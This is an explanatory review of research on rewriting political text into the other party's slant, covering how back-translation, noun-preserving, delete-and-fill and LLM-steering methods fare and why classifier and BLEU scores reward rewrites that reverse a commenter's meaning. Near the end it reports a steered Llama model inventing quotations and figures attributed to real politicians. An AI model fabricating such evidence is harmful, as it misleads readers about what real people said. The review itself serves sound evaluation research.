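The number τ is the temperature. At a high temperature the weights are fairly even, and at a low one nearly all the weight goes to the highest-scoring word. For three candidate words with invented scores, the weights are:

| Word | Score | Weight at τ = 1 | Weight at τ = 0.5 | Weight at τ = 0.1 |
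|---|---|---|---|---|
| "praying" | 2 | 66.5% | 86.7% | over 99.9% |
| "thankful" | 1 | 24.5% | 11.7% | under 0.1% |
| "proud" | 0 | 9.0% | 1.6% | under 0.1% |

The temperature falls as training goes on. Early on, the classifier receives a mixture of words that nobody could write, but the mixture carries useful information about the possible word choices. Later, it receives something close to the actual sentence. The decoder could instead choose real words and be rewarded when the classifier assigns them the target slant, but Prabhumoye's doctoral thesis, *Controllable Text Generation And Ethical Implications* (2021), notes that this tends to make training unstable.

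### How often did the classifier accept the rewrites?

The main comparison is with Shen and colleagues' "cross-aligned" auto-encoder, which encodes a sentence and writes it out in either style without any translation step. During training, extra networks learn to distinguish real sentences in a style from the system's rewrites, and the system learns to produce rewrites that those networks classify as real.

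That method assumes both collections have the same mix of content and differ only in style. The congressional comments probably violate this assumption, because comments on the two parties' pages cover different subjects. If Republican pages get more comments about Obamacare, convincing Republican rewrites will have to mention Obamacare more often, whatever the Democratic originals were about.

These are the shares of rewrites that the style classifier assigned to the target party:

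| System | Democratic to Republican | Republican to Democratic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back-translation | 95.47% | 80.55% | 88.01% |
| Cross-aligned auto-encoder | 86.20% | 65.44% | 75.82% |
| Plain auto-encoder | 64.05% | 60.76% | 62.41% |

Copying the input would score about 8%, since the classifier labels 92% of real comments correctly. All three systems therefore change the comments a great deal. Prabhumoye and colleagues also tried Hu, Yang and colleagues' system, but it reached only 50.98% on the political comments, and they left it out of their tables.

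The 12-point lead over the cross-aligned system is large, but the comparison wasn't entirely fair. The classifier that graded the rewrites appears to be the same one that guided the decoders during training. The paper refers to a single classifier for both jobs, and the code that Prabhumoye and colleagues released includes only one for politics. They trained it on separate comments, which prevents one kind of leakage, but the decoders could still have learned to exploit its weaknesses, while the cross-aligned system had never trained against it. A fresh classifier, or people asked to guess the party, would have been a better test.

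All three systems were better at making Democrats' comments sound Republican than the reverse. The paper doesn't explain this. Perhaps Republican pages have more distinctive stock phrases, such as "praying for you". Or the classifier might tend to label garbled sentences Republican, which would help every system in that direction. The classifier's accuracy for each party would help settle this, but the paper gives only the combined figure.

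The 95.47% is also higher than the classifier's 92% accuracy on real comments, so the rewritten sentences may be more recognisably Republican than what people on Republican pages write. That is good for passing a classifier test but worrying if the aim is to sound like a real person.

### What did the human judges compare?

Eleven graduate students, none of whom had co-written the paper, judged how well the rewrites kept the meaning. For each original, they saw one rewrite each from the back-translation and cross-aligned systems, in random order. They chose the one that better kept the original's "semantic intent" while changing its political position, or gave no preference.

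The judges preferred the back-translation system in 39.55% of cases and the cross-aligned system in 14.55%, and had no preference in 45.90%. These figures are consistent with 11 judges each assessing 40 political comments. When the judges did have a preference, they chose the back-translation system about 73% of the time. It did particularly well on longer sentences, where the judges preferred it 47.27% of the time and the cross-aligned system 12.5%, in combined results from the political test and a similar one on gender.

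None of this measures how often the rewrites kept the meaning. A judge could prefer the better of two rewrites that both failed, and "no preference" could mean that the two were equally good or equally bad. Prabhumoye and colleagues took the frequent lack of preference as a sign that such systems still fell short of human expectations.

The cross-aligned system was also weak competition, so outperforming it isn't much of an achievement. The paper's sample outputs include a longer version of the Visclosky comment, "as a hoosier, i thank you, rep. visclosky" (a Hoosier is someone from Indiana). The cross-aligned system turned it into "a lot, i am proud of you", followed by a marker for an unknown word. The back-translation system wrote "as a hoosier, i'm praying for you sir", which is obviously better.

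Judges also rated fluency from 1 (unreadable) to 4 (perfect). On political comments, the back-translation system averaged 2.87 and the cross-aligned system 2.79. With only 60 sentences from each system and no reported margin of error, that gap is too small to show which system was more fluent. Across all the tasks, the back-translation system's lead was small on short sentences (3.11 against 3.05) and larger on long ones (2.62 against 2.18).

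The evidence that the slant changed comes entirely from the classifier, because the meaning test didn't measure whether a rewrite sounded like the other party and the fluency test measured only readability.

The same paper tested the method on two other tasks, changing a reviewer's apparent gender and turning positive reviews into negative ones or the reverse:

| Task | Transfer accuracy, back-translation | Transfer accuracy, cross-aligned | Meaning preferred, back-translation | Meaning preferred, cross-aligned |
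|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political slant | 88.01% | 75.82% | 39.55% | 14.55% |
| Gender | 57.04% | 60.40% | 43.41% | 15.23% |
| Sentiment | 87.22% | 80.43% | 23.18% | 35.91% |

Politics was the only task on which the system came out ahead on both measures. It did worst at changing gender, even though gender was the only trait for which there was evidence that translation hides it. The system's success with politics may therefore owe more to strong party cues in the comments than to the translation into French removing the author's style.

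Prabhumoye and colleagues blamed the sentiment task itself for their system's poor result on preserving meaning, since reversing a review's sentiment while keeping its meaning is hard, perhaps impossible. That seems right, but the same problem applies to at least part of their political task, where sentiment also helps to reveal the slant.

### Reading the rewrites

The published examples are a better guide to what the system did than any of the scores. They were presumably chosen to be informative, so typical output could be better or worse.

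One of the best rewrites turns a Republican comment into a Democratic one. The original is "i will continue praying for you and the decisions made by our government!" The rewrite is "i will continue to fight for you and the rest of our democracy!" It is fluent and keeps the supportive tone, and the change from praying to fighting is a believable party cue. Prabhumoye and colleagues used it in their conference talk. But it keeps little of what the commenter said, because praying for the government's decisions and fighting for democracy are different promises.

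In another Democratic comment, the writer thanks "attorney general harris", presumably Kamala Harris, who was California's attorney general before she became a Democratic senator. The Republican version begins "thanks lawmaker" and ends with thanks to "senator scott", most likely Tim Scott, a Republican from South Carolina. The rewrite keeps the gratitude but changes who receives it, a mistake that would make it useless for a real message. A classifier that has learned politicians' names could still count it as a success.

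The system preserves criticism poorly. It rewrote the Republican-labelled comment "tom, i wish u would bring change" as the Democratic "brian, i am proud to have you representing me", which changes the addressee and turns a complaint into praise. In another comment, the writer accuses a politician of being "all talk and no action" and asks why they don't "have some guts like breitbart". The rewrite includes the phrase "you have a lot of respect as breitbart", which turns the insult into a garbled compliment but still names the right-wing website, even though the sentence is meant to sound Democratic.

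In the worst failure, a Democratic comment thanks someone "for standing up for justice and against bigotry", followed by a list that includes racism, homophobia and sexism. The Republican version begins "thanks for standing up for the constitution and get rid of obamacare" and ends with "homophobie, cut, and actuality".

The word "homophobie" is French. The decoder probably had no English word for it in its vocabulary and copied it from the French translation. The demand to get rid of Obamacare is a more serious error, because the original doesn't mention health care. The system replaced opposition to bigotry with an unrelated policy demand that is common on Republican pages, and attributed it to somebody who never expressed it. This changes the content and the stance, not only the slant. "Constitution" and "obamacare" are also the kind of words that would raise a party classifier's score.

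Prabhumoye and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that the generated sentences "do not always adequately preserve meaning", and add that separating style from content is hard even for humans.

Prabhumoye's thesis three years later describes the general difficulties more bluntly. It lists the lack of good measures for meaning and style, and the risk that datasets may contain confounding variables, meaning other differences that happen to go along with the style. It also defines a style, in practice, as a group of sentences that share a label. By that definition, anything more common on Republican pages counts as Republican style, including a wish to repeal Obamacare. The system's output makes sense for that task, which is different from rewriting someone's message in another party's words.

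## Did later systems change the party signal without changing the message?

Later systems did this only partly. Systems published between 2018 and 2021 kept far more of a comment's wording than back-translation did, and style classifiers still assigned most of their rewrites to the target party. But many of the published rewrites reverse the commenter's meaning by changing a word or two. Three teams tested such systems on the congressional comments, and none asked people whether the rewrites sounded like the other party.

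### Penalising changed nouns

The back-translation system did not directly penalize changing the subject of a comment. Tian, Hu and Yu (2018) added such a penalty in *Structured Content Preservation for Unsupervised Text Style Transfer*. They reasoned that nouns carry most of the content in restaurant reviews and political comments, so a good rewrite should keep the original nouns or use others with similar meanings.

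Their system starts with an auto-encoder that also receives the comment's party label. To get a rewrite, the program switches the label before the writing stage. Training then minimises this total:

L = L_recon + 0.2 · L_class + 0.1 · L_noun + 0.5 · L_lm

The first two terms are roughly the reconstruction and classifier losses of the back-translation system. The other two protect the content.

For the noun penalty, a program lists the nouns in the original and in the rewrite. The system represents each noun as a list of numbers, pairs it with its nearest match in the other sentence, and adds up the distances between the pairs. It multiplies the sum by

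γ = 1 + |n′ − n| / n

where n and n′ are the numbers of nouns in the original and the rewrite. Take "thank you for protecting our schools and teachers", with invented distances. If the rewrite has "schools and families", the distances might be 0 and 0.4, for a penalty of 0.4. If it has only "our constitution", one pair remains, at a distance of perhaps 0.8. The missing noun raises γ to 1.5, so the penalty is 1.2.

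The last term comes from a language model trained to predict comments from their nouns and party label. It gives a low probability to each word in a rewrite that doesn't suit the original's nouns, so the system gets feedback on which words are the problem.

Tian and colleagues compared their system on the political comments with back-translation and with the earlier method of Hu, Yang and colleagues. BLEU here measures a rewrite's overlap with the original comment, so an exact copy scores 100.

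| System | Transfer accuracy | BLEU | Noun distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues | 92.4% | 56.6 | 2.84 |
| Hu, Yang and colleagues | 90.7% | 47.5 | 3.52 |
| Back-translation | 86.5% | 7.38 | 7.30 |

The noun distance is a slightly unfair measure, since only one of the three systems was trained to reduce it. Back-translation's BLEU score of 7.38 is more striking, because it means the method replaced nearly all of the commenter's wording. This fits the garbled outputs of the 2018 system.

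The paper doesn't print any of the new political rewrites, so their quality is hard to judge. Tian and colleagues also report success in human evaluation, but their judges saw only restaurant reviews, so nobody rated the political rewrites. For the reviews, the judges preferred the new system in 56% of cases and back-translation in 4%.

### Deleting the party words and filling the gaps

A simpler approach is to replace the words that mark one party with words that mark the other. Li and colleagues introduced a version of this in 2018 called Delete, Retrieve, Generate. It deletes the phrases that mark the original style, finds a similar sentence in the target style, and uses a neural network to combine that sentence's markers with the remaining text. They tested it on product reviews, restaurant reviews and image captions, and other teams applied the idea to political text.

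Sudhakar, Upadhyay and Maheswaran (2019), in *Transforming Delete, Retrieve, Generate Approach for Controlled Text Style Transfer*, improved the deletion step. Their classifier is a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. It computes many sets of attention weights, which indicate how much each word matters to a particular calculation. They tested each set by deleting its most heavily weighted words, and kept the set whose deletions made the classifier's prediction least certain. A small language model then wrote a new sentence from the remaining words and the target party's label.

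In *Politeness Transfer*, Madaan, Setlur and colleagues (2020) built a "tag and generate" system, mainly to make emails more polite, and also tested it on the political comments. It looks for phrases much more typical of one party's sentences than of the other's. One network replaces those phrases with placeholders, and a second fills in phrases typical of the target party. An advantage is that anyone can read the intermediate text, which might be "we will ___ trump", and see what the system treated as style.

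These are the results on the political comments:

| Tested by | System | Transfer accuracy | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madaan and colleagues | Tag and generate | 87.74% | 68.44 |
| Madaan and colleagues | Delete, Retrieve, Generate | 69.79% | 25.69 |
| Madaan and colleagues | Back-translation | 88.49% | 10.71 |
| Madaan and colleagues | Cross-aligned auto-encoder | 77.71% | 3.17 |
| Sudhakar and colleagues | Improved deletion | 71.2% | 79.2 |
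| Sudhakar and colleagues | Back-translation | 88.0% | 40.2 |

Tag and generate nearly matched back-translation's accuracy and had more than six times its BLEU score, but human ratings were less favorable. Ten people rated how well 100 political rewrites kept the content, on a scale from 1 to 5. Tag and generate averaged 3.2, against 2.9 for Delete, Retrieve, Generate, and its grammar averaged 2.7. In tests by Sudhakar and colleagues, people preferred the content from the group's new system in 69% of cases and from back-translation in 22%.

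Neither team asked judges which party a sentence sounded like, which is the most important question here. Madaan and colleagues thought personal bias would affect the answers, and Sudhakar and colleagues thought the task was too hard for online workers. Those are fair worries, but if ordinary readers can't tell which party a sentence sounds like, it is unclear what the system has transferred.

Examples from Madaan and colleagues show that a rewrite can keep most of the words and still change the message. A Democratic comment, "we will resist trump", becomes "we will be praying for trump". In a Republican comment about a video in which "black patriots demand impeachment of obama", the patriots instead demand "to endorse obama". Another Republican comment, "mr. trump is good but mr. marco rubio is great!!", becomes the same sentence about Schumer and Pallone, two Democrats. In each case the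 system replaced the words that signaled the party, but those words also carried the comment's meaning.

Sudhakar and colleagues' system produced similar results. It changed agreement with "senator paul's actions" into agreement with "elizabeth warren's actions". It also changed a comment thanking a senator for supporting "a strong public education system" into one that praises "a strong constitutional system" and adds the name Scott. Back-translation did worse on the same comment, thanking the senator for a vote on a balanced budget amendment.

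Lee, Tian and colleagues (2021) explain in *Enhancing Content Preservation in Text Style Transfer Using Reverse Attention* that deletion goes wrong because it assumes each word carries either style or content, when many words carry both. "Delicious", for example, is positive and also shows that the subject is food. They therefore weaken style words instead of removing them, so a word with an attention weight of 0.7 as a style marker keeps 0.3 of its strength. They tested this only on restaurant and film reviews. It might help with "obamacare", which names a law and also hints at the speaker's side. It would do little for "resist", because weakening the party signal there weakens the opinion just as much.

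### Why the scores don't compare across papers

Hu, Yang and colleagues' method reached 50.98% accuracy on political comments, about chance, when Prabhumoye and colleagues ran it. Tian and colleagues ran it a few months later and got 90.7%. That 40-point gap is far bigger than the 6-point gap between the best and worst systems in Tian and colleagues' table.

Several things could explain it. Zhiting Hu, one of the method's inventors, worked on the later paper and presumably knew how to get good results from the method. The two teams also used different classifiers to score the outputs. Finally, Tian and colleagues say they prepared the political data the same way as their review data, from which they dropped sentences longer than 15 words. Political sentences average about 16 words, so this would have removed many of the longer, harder ones. Whatever the reason, a baseline's score depends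 heavily on who runs it, and a new system can look good because the baseline was set up badly.

Back-translation has the opposite pattern. Its accuracy ranges only from 86.5% to 88.5% across four papers, while its BLEU score is 7.38 in one, 10.71 in another and 40.2 in a third. The 40.2 probably comes from a way of calculating BLEU that gives higher scores. On restaurant reviews, Sudhakar and colleagues report a BLEU score of 58.0 for Delete, Retrieve, Generate, while the other two teams both report about 37. Sudhakar and colleagues' score of 79.2 on politics therefore doesn't show that their system preserves more of the original text than Madaan and colleagues' system, which scored 68.44.

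Even within a single paper, a higher score doesn't always mean a better system. Madaan and colleagues tested a trivial system on restaurant reviews that added "but overall it sucked" to every positive sentence and "but overall it was perfect" to every negative one. It scored 91.3% for accuracy and 61.44 for BLEU, compared with 86.6% and 47.14 for their real system. A political equivalent would add "god bless" or "resist" to the end of every comment.

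People who do the task properly can score badly on automatic measures. Sudhakar and colleagues had people rewrite the restaurant reviews, and those rewrites scored 75.2% for accuracy and 58.1 for BLEU, while their own system scored 87.3% and 71.0. They concluded that automatic scores can't be trusted on their own and suggested GLEU, which compares the output with both the original and a human rewrite. GLEU is a sensible idea, but the political comments have no human rewrites to compare against.

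### From comments to headlines and articles

News is better suited to studying slant without a change of message, because outlets on both sides often cover the same event. In 2018, Chen and colleagues tried to turn left-leaning headlines into right-leaning ones and vice versa. They used articles about 2,781 events from AllSides, a website that groups coverage by political leaning, and a cross-aligned auto-encoder like the one Prabhumoye and colleagues had outperformed. The rewritten headlines shared few words with the real headlines from the other side, and Chen and colleagues said the main limitation was lost content.

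In *Viable Threat on News Reading*, Gupta, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) moved to full articles with a different aim, which was to show that someone controlling a news aggregator could feed readers slanted versions of real stories. They trained one copy of GPT-2, an early language model, on about 86,000 left-leaning articles and another on about 44,000 right-leaning ones, and had each continue from the text of a real article. They also used a second model, GROVER, which writes an article to fit a given headline, date, author and outlet.

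The generated text was fluent. Eighty people saw pairs of short excerpts, one human and one generated, and mistook the generated one for the human one 49% of the time with GPT-2 and 46% with GROVER. Twenty-four of them then judged the slant of generated excerpts. They saw a left or right bias 92% of the time, but with just two sides to choose from, their choice matched the classifier's rating only 63% of the time.

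The models invented facts, so this wasn't slant transfer in the strict sense. A story about farm labour and a White House meeting became one about the wider economy and a meeting in San Jose. Gupta and colleagues told their judges to ignore factual accuracy.

Liu, Jia and Vosoughi (2021), in *A Transformer-based Framework for Neutralizing and Reversing the Political Polarity of News*, came closest to a proper test. They wanted to make news palatable to readers on the other side, and they say explicitly that an anti-immigration article must not become a pro-immigration one. A classifier first finds the sentences that carry the most slant, and the system rewrites only those. The rewriting network learns to put shuffled sentences back in order, to satisfy a classifier, and to recover the original after rewriting it into another slant and back. This last task has the largest weight, and it partly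 fills the gap in the 2018 objective. But it only checks that the original comes back, so a system could pass by learning to change "resist" to "support" and then back again.

A full article is labeled "liberal" if it appeared in an outlet with a liberal audience, so a model may learn the outlet's house style along with its politics. Liu and colleagues raised this concern about the smaller AllSides collection and gathered about 365,000 articles from more outlets to reduce the problem.

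They then asked readers about the texts' politics, which the teams working on Facebook comments hadn't done. In the reversal test, 148 people rated texts from 1 (extremely liberal) to 7 (extremely conservative) without knowing which were originals. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the rewriting had no effect.

| Original text | Rating before | Rating after | p-value |
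|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal headlines | 3.60 | 4.84 | 0.008 |
| Liberal articles | 3.48 | 4.27 | 0.010 |
| Conservative headlines | 4.18 | 3.21 | 0.078 |
| Conservative articles | 4.41 | 3.96 | 0.222 |

Readers noticed a shift of about one point on a seven-point scale when liberal headlines were rewritten as conservative. The evidence for the other direction is weak. Readers placed the original conservative headlines at 4.18, barely to the right of the midpoint, which suggests that the label and readers' impressions didn't match well even before rewriting. A separate group judged neutralised texts, and none of the changes in their ratings was statistically significant at the 0.05 level.

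When readers saw both versions together, 76% agreed that the system had reversed the headlines' politics, yet 79% agreed that the headlines expressed the same political views. If the same people answered both questions, at least 55% agreed with both statements. This could be evidence that slant can change while opinion stays the same, or it could mean that some people agree with any statement in a survey. When Liu and colleagues highlighted sentences at random, 31% still agreed that those sentences were the more political ones.

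Some of Liu and colleagues' sample headlines keep the original message, but others add or remove facts. In the best example, Trump accuses the FBI and the Justice Department of "favoring Democrats", and the conservative version changes this to "bias against Republicans". The accusation is the same and only the emphasis changes, which is what slant transfer should do. Another original describes a policy that could split up families "who enter US illegally". The liberal version says the administration is considering "tearing families apart" and drops the word "illegally", which removes a fact as well as changing the tone. A neutralised headline about a budget vote adds the word "narrowly", which wasn't in the original. Liu and colleagues admit that their tool can't guarantee that the message survives.

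### Can slant be separated from content at all?

Tian and colleagues ran into this problem in their training objective. Their system preserved less wording on political comments than on restaurant reviews (a BLEU score of 56.6 against 63.3), which they attributed to politicians' names. A name like Donald Trump indicates which party's page a comment came from, so the classifier rewards the system for changing it. But a name is also a noun, so the noun penalty discourages changing it. No choice of weights resolves this conflict, because the same word is both the party signal and the content.

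Names distinguish left from right in news articles as well as in Facebook comments. Gupta and colleagues compared word frequencies in left-leaning and right-leaning news, and in positive and negative reviews. The words whose frequencies differed most in the reviews included "excellent", "wonderful", "terrible" and "rude". In the news, they were mostly names, such as Aleppo and Netanyahu. Methods that worked on reviews had an easier problem, because a program can replace "excellent" with "terrible" and still describe the same restaurant, whereas replacing "Aleppo" changes what the text is about.

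A program can wrongly pair opposites as translations of each other, as a study of YouTube comments shows. In *We Don't Speak the Same Language*, KhudaBukhsh, Sarkar and colleagues (2020) collected 86.6 million comments on videos from four American news channels and treated the English of CNN's and Fox News's commenters as two separate languages. They computed word representations separately for each channel and aligned the two sets using very common words as fixed points. To translate a CNN word, the program picks the Fox word that appears in the most similar contexts.

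In 2020, 90.2% of 5,000 frequent words translated to themselves, which leaves about 490 that didn't. The percentage falls to 61.1% when the program has much less text to learn from, so it isn't a fixed measure of how far apart the two audiences are. Some of the remaining pairs are two names for the same thing, such as "pelosi" and the insult "pelousy". Others differ in meaning, with "democrats" translating to "republicans", "solar" to "fossil", and "kkk" to "blm". When KhudaBukhsh and colleagues translated three-word phrases, "black lives matter" in CNN English became "all lives matter" in Fox English.

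The last pair are rival slogans rather than translations, and many people say the second to reject the first. The program pairs them because each audience uses its own slogan in the same contexts and with the same approval. "Republicans are traitors" on one channel and "Democrats are traitors" on the other also fit this pattern.

This matters for slant transfer because a system trained on non-parallel data has much the same information. From context alone, "estate tax" and "death tax" look like a pair, and so do "black lives matter" and "all lives matter", but swapping the second pair replaces the message instead of keeping it. Easy swaps may also be rare. KhudaBukhsh and colleagues found that 23 of 100 sampled mismatched pairs were near-synonyms, but their examples include "lmao" and "lol", which have nothing to do with politics.

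One view is that slant is a set of cues about affiliation, and a good system changes only those cues. Liu and colleagues aimed for this, and Prabhumoye and colleagues meant roughly the same thing by preserving a commenter's intent. The "death tax" and FBI headline examples support this view. Another view is that slant consists of topic and opinion. People sound Republican because of what they bring up and which side they take, so holding those constant leaves little to transfer. Hu and colleagues illustrate the underlying difficulty with reviews that mention pizza. Most people love pizza, so these reviews are probably positive, and a program can't easily separate mentions of the food from praise.

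A writer can change the party cues in some sentences without changing the message, but in more of them the message changes too. The cues are easy to change where both parties have a name for the same thing, or where the message is as thin as "thank you". Comments about gun control or Planned Parenthood are harder. A skilled human could still keep the opinion and change the speaker, for example "as a gun owner and lifelong republican, thank you for voting for background checks", but that invents a biography for the author. Such sentences are also probably rare on Republican pages, so a system that learns from those pages has little chance to learn this method. It will learn to write sentences opposing background checks instead. No one has measured what share of real political comments allow a change of slant that keeps the message intact.

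### A rewrite that passes every test

Suppose a system rewrites the invented Democratic comment "thank you senator for fighting to protect planned parenthood" by changing "protect" to "defund".

A style classifier trained on comments from 2016 would very likely label this Republican, since defunding Planned Parenthood was a Republican cause. It is perfectly fluent. The nouns are identical, so Tian and colleagues' noun penalty is zero. For BLEU, 8 of the 9 words match, as do 6 of the 8 two-word runs, 4 of the 7 three-word runs and 3 of the 6 four-word runs. The score is the fourth root of the product of those fractions:

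BLEU = 100 × (8/9 × 6/8 × 4/7 × 3/6)^(1/4) ≈ 66

That score is higher than the 56.6 Tian and colleagues reported and close to Madaan and colleagues' 68.44, even though the rewrite thanks the senator for doing the opposite of what the commenter wanted. The rewrite would also pass Liu and colleagues' round trip if the system turns "defund" back into "protect".

By contrast, the rewrite "god bless you sir for standing up for planned parenthood" keeps the thanks and the position, and sounds more like the comments on Republican pages. Its BLEU score is zero because it shares no three-word sequence with the original. The classifier might well reject it too, because people who defend Planned Parenthood are usually Democrats. The rewrite that reverses the message does better on the automatic tests.

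### What a sound test would need

In a better test, judges would answer four separate questions about each rewrite: whether it is addressed to the same person or group as the original, whether it requests or approves of the same thing, whether it takes the same side, and whether it adds any facts. "Defund" fails the third question, and the swap from Rand Paul to Elizabeth Warren fails because it changes whose actions the commenter supports. Judges should pass or fail each rewrite instead of choosing between two systems.

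Readers from both parties should judge slant by guessing each author's party, with real comments mixed in and politicians' names hidden. If they can't guess the party of the real comments either, there wasn't much slant to transfer. Readers have personal biases, but the question is still worth asking if the panel is balanced. A classifier can still help with large numbers of sentences, provided it is a new one trained on comments about matching topics.

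The test should also include some deliberately bad systems: one that copies the input, one that returns a random comment from the other party, and one that adds a stock phrase to the end. Any measure that ranks one of these near the top is useless. A few hundred comments rewritten by members of the other party would be even more valuable, because they would show how well the task can be done.

Finally, researchers should report how many rewrites pass every test, because this can't be worked out from separate averages. If 70% of a system's rewrites change the slant and 70% keep the meaning, the share that do both could be anywhere from 40% to 70%. At the low end, the other 60% of rewrites would each do only one.

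## How well do large language models rewrite text in a partisan style?

Large language models can write in a recognisable partisan voice when asked, but hardly anyone has tested whether they can put an existing message into that voice without changing what it says. One team tried a general model on the congressional comments in 2024 and got very poor scores, probably more because of the scoring method than the model.

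Unlike the systems of 2018 to 2021, a general language model needs no party-labelled sentences, because its training text already includes a lot of political writing. The user asks the model to rewrite a text in the target style while keeping its meaning. The user can also add conditions that the older systems could not accept, such as keeping every name.

Instructed models tend to make different mistakes from decoders trained against a party classifier. Those decoders got a better score for writing "obamacare", whatever the original text was about. An instructed model isn't scored by such a classifier, and it typically changes the text too little.

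Instructions work well for some other styles. Mukherjee, Ojha and Dušek (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Actually Good at Text Style Transfer?*, asked GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model, to turn positive English sentences negative and negative ones positive. Without examples to imitate, it produced the intended sentiment 93.4% of the time, according to a classifier. Human judges gave 50 of its outputs an average of 4.96 out of 5 for preserving the content. Some smaller open models needed extra training, but 400 examples were enough to raise the accuracy of one of them, BLOOM-7B, from 37.8% to 91.2%.

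That content score is weaker evidence of preserved meaning than it seems. In one test sentence, GPT-3.5 changed "i will be back" to "I will not be back". Judges can only call this faithful if "content" means everything except the opinion. By that standard, changing "protect planned parenthood" to "defund planned parenthood" also preserves the content.

### The test on the congressional comments

Lai, Hangya and Fraser (2024), in *Style-Specific Neurons for Steering LLMs in Text Style Transfer*, gave the comments to LLaMA-3, an open model from Meta, with an instruction to change the style and maintain the meaning. They also tried switching off some of the model's neurons and adjusting how it chooses words. These are the shares of rewrites that a classifier assigned to the target party:

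| Model | Democratic to Republican | Republican to Democratic |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 8B, unmodified | 35.5% | 48.2% |
| LLaMA-3 8B, modified | 37.8% | 50.3% |
| LLaMA-3 70B, unmodified | 36.0% | 49.4% |
| LLaMA-3 70B, modified | 43.7% | 51.3% |

The back-translation system scored 95% and 81% in 2018, so these results look like a big step backwards. Without modification, the 70B model scored only about one point higher than the 8B model, despite having almost nine times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network).

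Copying may explain part of this. When Lai and colleagues asked LLaMA-3 8B to make polite sentences impolite, 34% of its outputs were identical to the input. They measured copying for politeness, formality and toxicity but not for politics. If a third of the political rewrites were also copies, even an accurate classifier would reject most of those copies.

The classifier is a bigger problem. Lai and colleagues used a public one called "distilbert-political-tweets", which was presumably trained on tweets and not on Facebook comments. They don't report how often it correctly identifies the party of the real comments, which matters because Yan and colleagues showed how badly party classifiers can do on unfamiliar kinds of text.

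As an invented example, suppose the classifier labels 70% of the real Democratic comments Democratic and 55% of the real Republican ones Republican. A program that copied every comment would then score 30% toward the Republican side and 45% toward the Democratic side. A program whose rewrites were indistinguishable from real comments would score only 55% and 70%, respectively. On these numbers, LLaMA-3 changed very little. But if the classifier were close to guessing, we could learn almost nothing about the model from the scores. Both programs in the example also score 15 points higher toward the Democratic side, though neither is more skilled in that direction, so the real gap of about 13 points isn't good evidence that LLaMA-3 writes better as a Democrat.

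Lastly, the test penalises the model for following its instructions to keep the meaning. If a comment defends Planned Parenthood, a faithful rewrite will too, and a classifier will usually label it Democratic. Other comments, such as "happy birthday jerry", have no slant to change.

Nobody seems to have published the same test for a newer model. LLaMA-3 is at least two generations behind the best systems, so its scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

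### Switching off a party's neurons

Lai and colleagues fed the model text from each party and listed the neurons with the highest activations for each. A neuron is a single unit in the network, and its activation is the number it produces for a piece of text. They then removed from the lists any neurons that appeared on both. To make a Democratic comment Republican, they set the activations of the Democratic-only neurons to zero, which makes Republican wording more probable.

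Switching off these neurons makes the text less fluent, because the model starts stringing together words of the target style. To repair this, the method compares the word probabilities in the network's final layer with those a few layers earlier. Words that become likely only in the final layer are probably side effects of the missing neurons, so the method adjusts their probabilities.

Lai and colleagues first used an existing method to identify the neurons in a language model associated with each party. Almost 95% of the neurons identified for one party were also identified for the other, and the method doesn't remove this overlap. Removing it improved accuracy in 11 of the 12 directions they tested across six styles. The exception was Democratic to Republican, where accuracy fell from 40.9% to 37.5%. Party was a difficult case for this approach, perhaps because both sets of comments are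 short, informal and addressed to a politician, and their political differences are small compared with these similarities.

### A partisan direction inside a model

A weighted combination of many numbers inside a model can indicate a party even if few individual neurons are specific to one, just as a thousand weakly partisan phrases can together indicate a newspaper's slant. *The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) looked for such a combination in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a slightly newer Meta model.

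Tam used 190,491 tweets that members of Congress posted between 2016 and 2023. The party labels are cleaner than those in the congressional comment corpus because each tweet is labeled with its author's party, while each comment is labeled with the party of the page's owner. As the model processes a tweet, each of its 32 layers produces a list of 4,096 numbers called a hidden state. For each layer, Tam trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the author's party from the hidden state. The probe gives each number a weight, and the weights together define a direction. A hidden state further along that direction indicates a more Republican tweet.

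The probe did little better than chance in the first few layers. Its AUC, the ranking measure that Yan and colleagues used, was above 0.92 by layer 14 and 0.945 at layer 18, which Tam chose for the experiments. On a stricter test, using tweets held out of the probe's training, the AUC was 0.935.

Tam also reports a Cohen's d of 1.94, meaning the gap between the two parties' average scores is 1.94 times their typical spread. That is good separation, but if the scores formed two bell curves of equal width, a cutoff halfway between them would still put about 17% of tweets on the wrong side.

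When Tam asked the model which party a tweet came from, it was right only 64.4% of the time. Tam concludes that the model encodes far more about party than its answers show. That may be true, but the probe also had the advantage of training on labelled tweets, while the model had to answer without any.

The direction the probe found mixes wording with topic, as Gentzkow and Shapiro's phrase list did. Tam used a second network to break the hidden states into simpler features and checked which tweets activated each one. One strongly Republican feature responds to complaints about the IRS, immigration enforcement, censorship and energy policy, while a strongly Democratic one responds to voting rights.

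### Pushing the model along that direction

Tam then changed the hidden state while the model was writing. With h as the hidden state and w as the partisan direction (scaled to length 1), the two basic operations are:

removal: h′ = h − (h · w)w

amplification: h′ = h + αw

With two numbers instead of 4,096, h could be (3, 4) and w could be (1, 0), so that only the first number carries partisanship. Removing partisanship from h gives (0, 4). The length of h is 5, so a 20% push toward the Republican side adds 1 to the first number and gives (4, 4), and the same push toward the Democratic side gives (2, 4). Tam used pushes of 15% to 30% on 150 unfinished sentences about contested issues.

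Pushing the model left or right often changed its output dramatically. Given the opening "Medicare for All would", it wrote of a "more equitable and effective" system when pushed left and "a nightmare for taxpayers" when pushed right. This reversed the stance rather than transferring the slant. The completions of "Bernie Sanders represents" came closest to slant transfer. The model wrote about "a champion of the working class" when pushed left and "the radical left" when pushed right, describing the same senator's politics in the words of opposite camps.

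The model also invented evidence. The "nightmare" line came with a quotation attributed to Mo Brooks, a real Republican congressman, that included a made-up range for the resulting tax increase. Tam found many such inventions, usually attributed to a real person from the appropriate side. This would be a serious fault in a rewriting tool, since the original author never cited anybody.

Tam gives examples and recurring patterns but doesn't report how many of the 150 completions shifted as intended, and some of the published ones didn't. When pushed right, the model still opposed repealing Obamacare. On enlarging the Supreme Court, it argued that a 13-member court would be constitutional when pushed right, and invented a warning from Barack Obama against the idea when pushed left. Removing the direction didn't reliably produce neutral text either. Without it, the model called Medicare for All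 "a step back for patient care".

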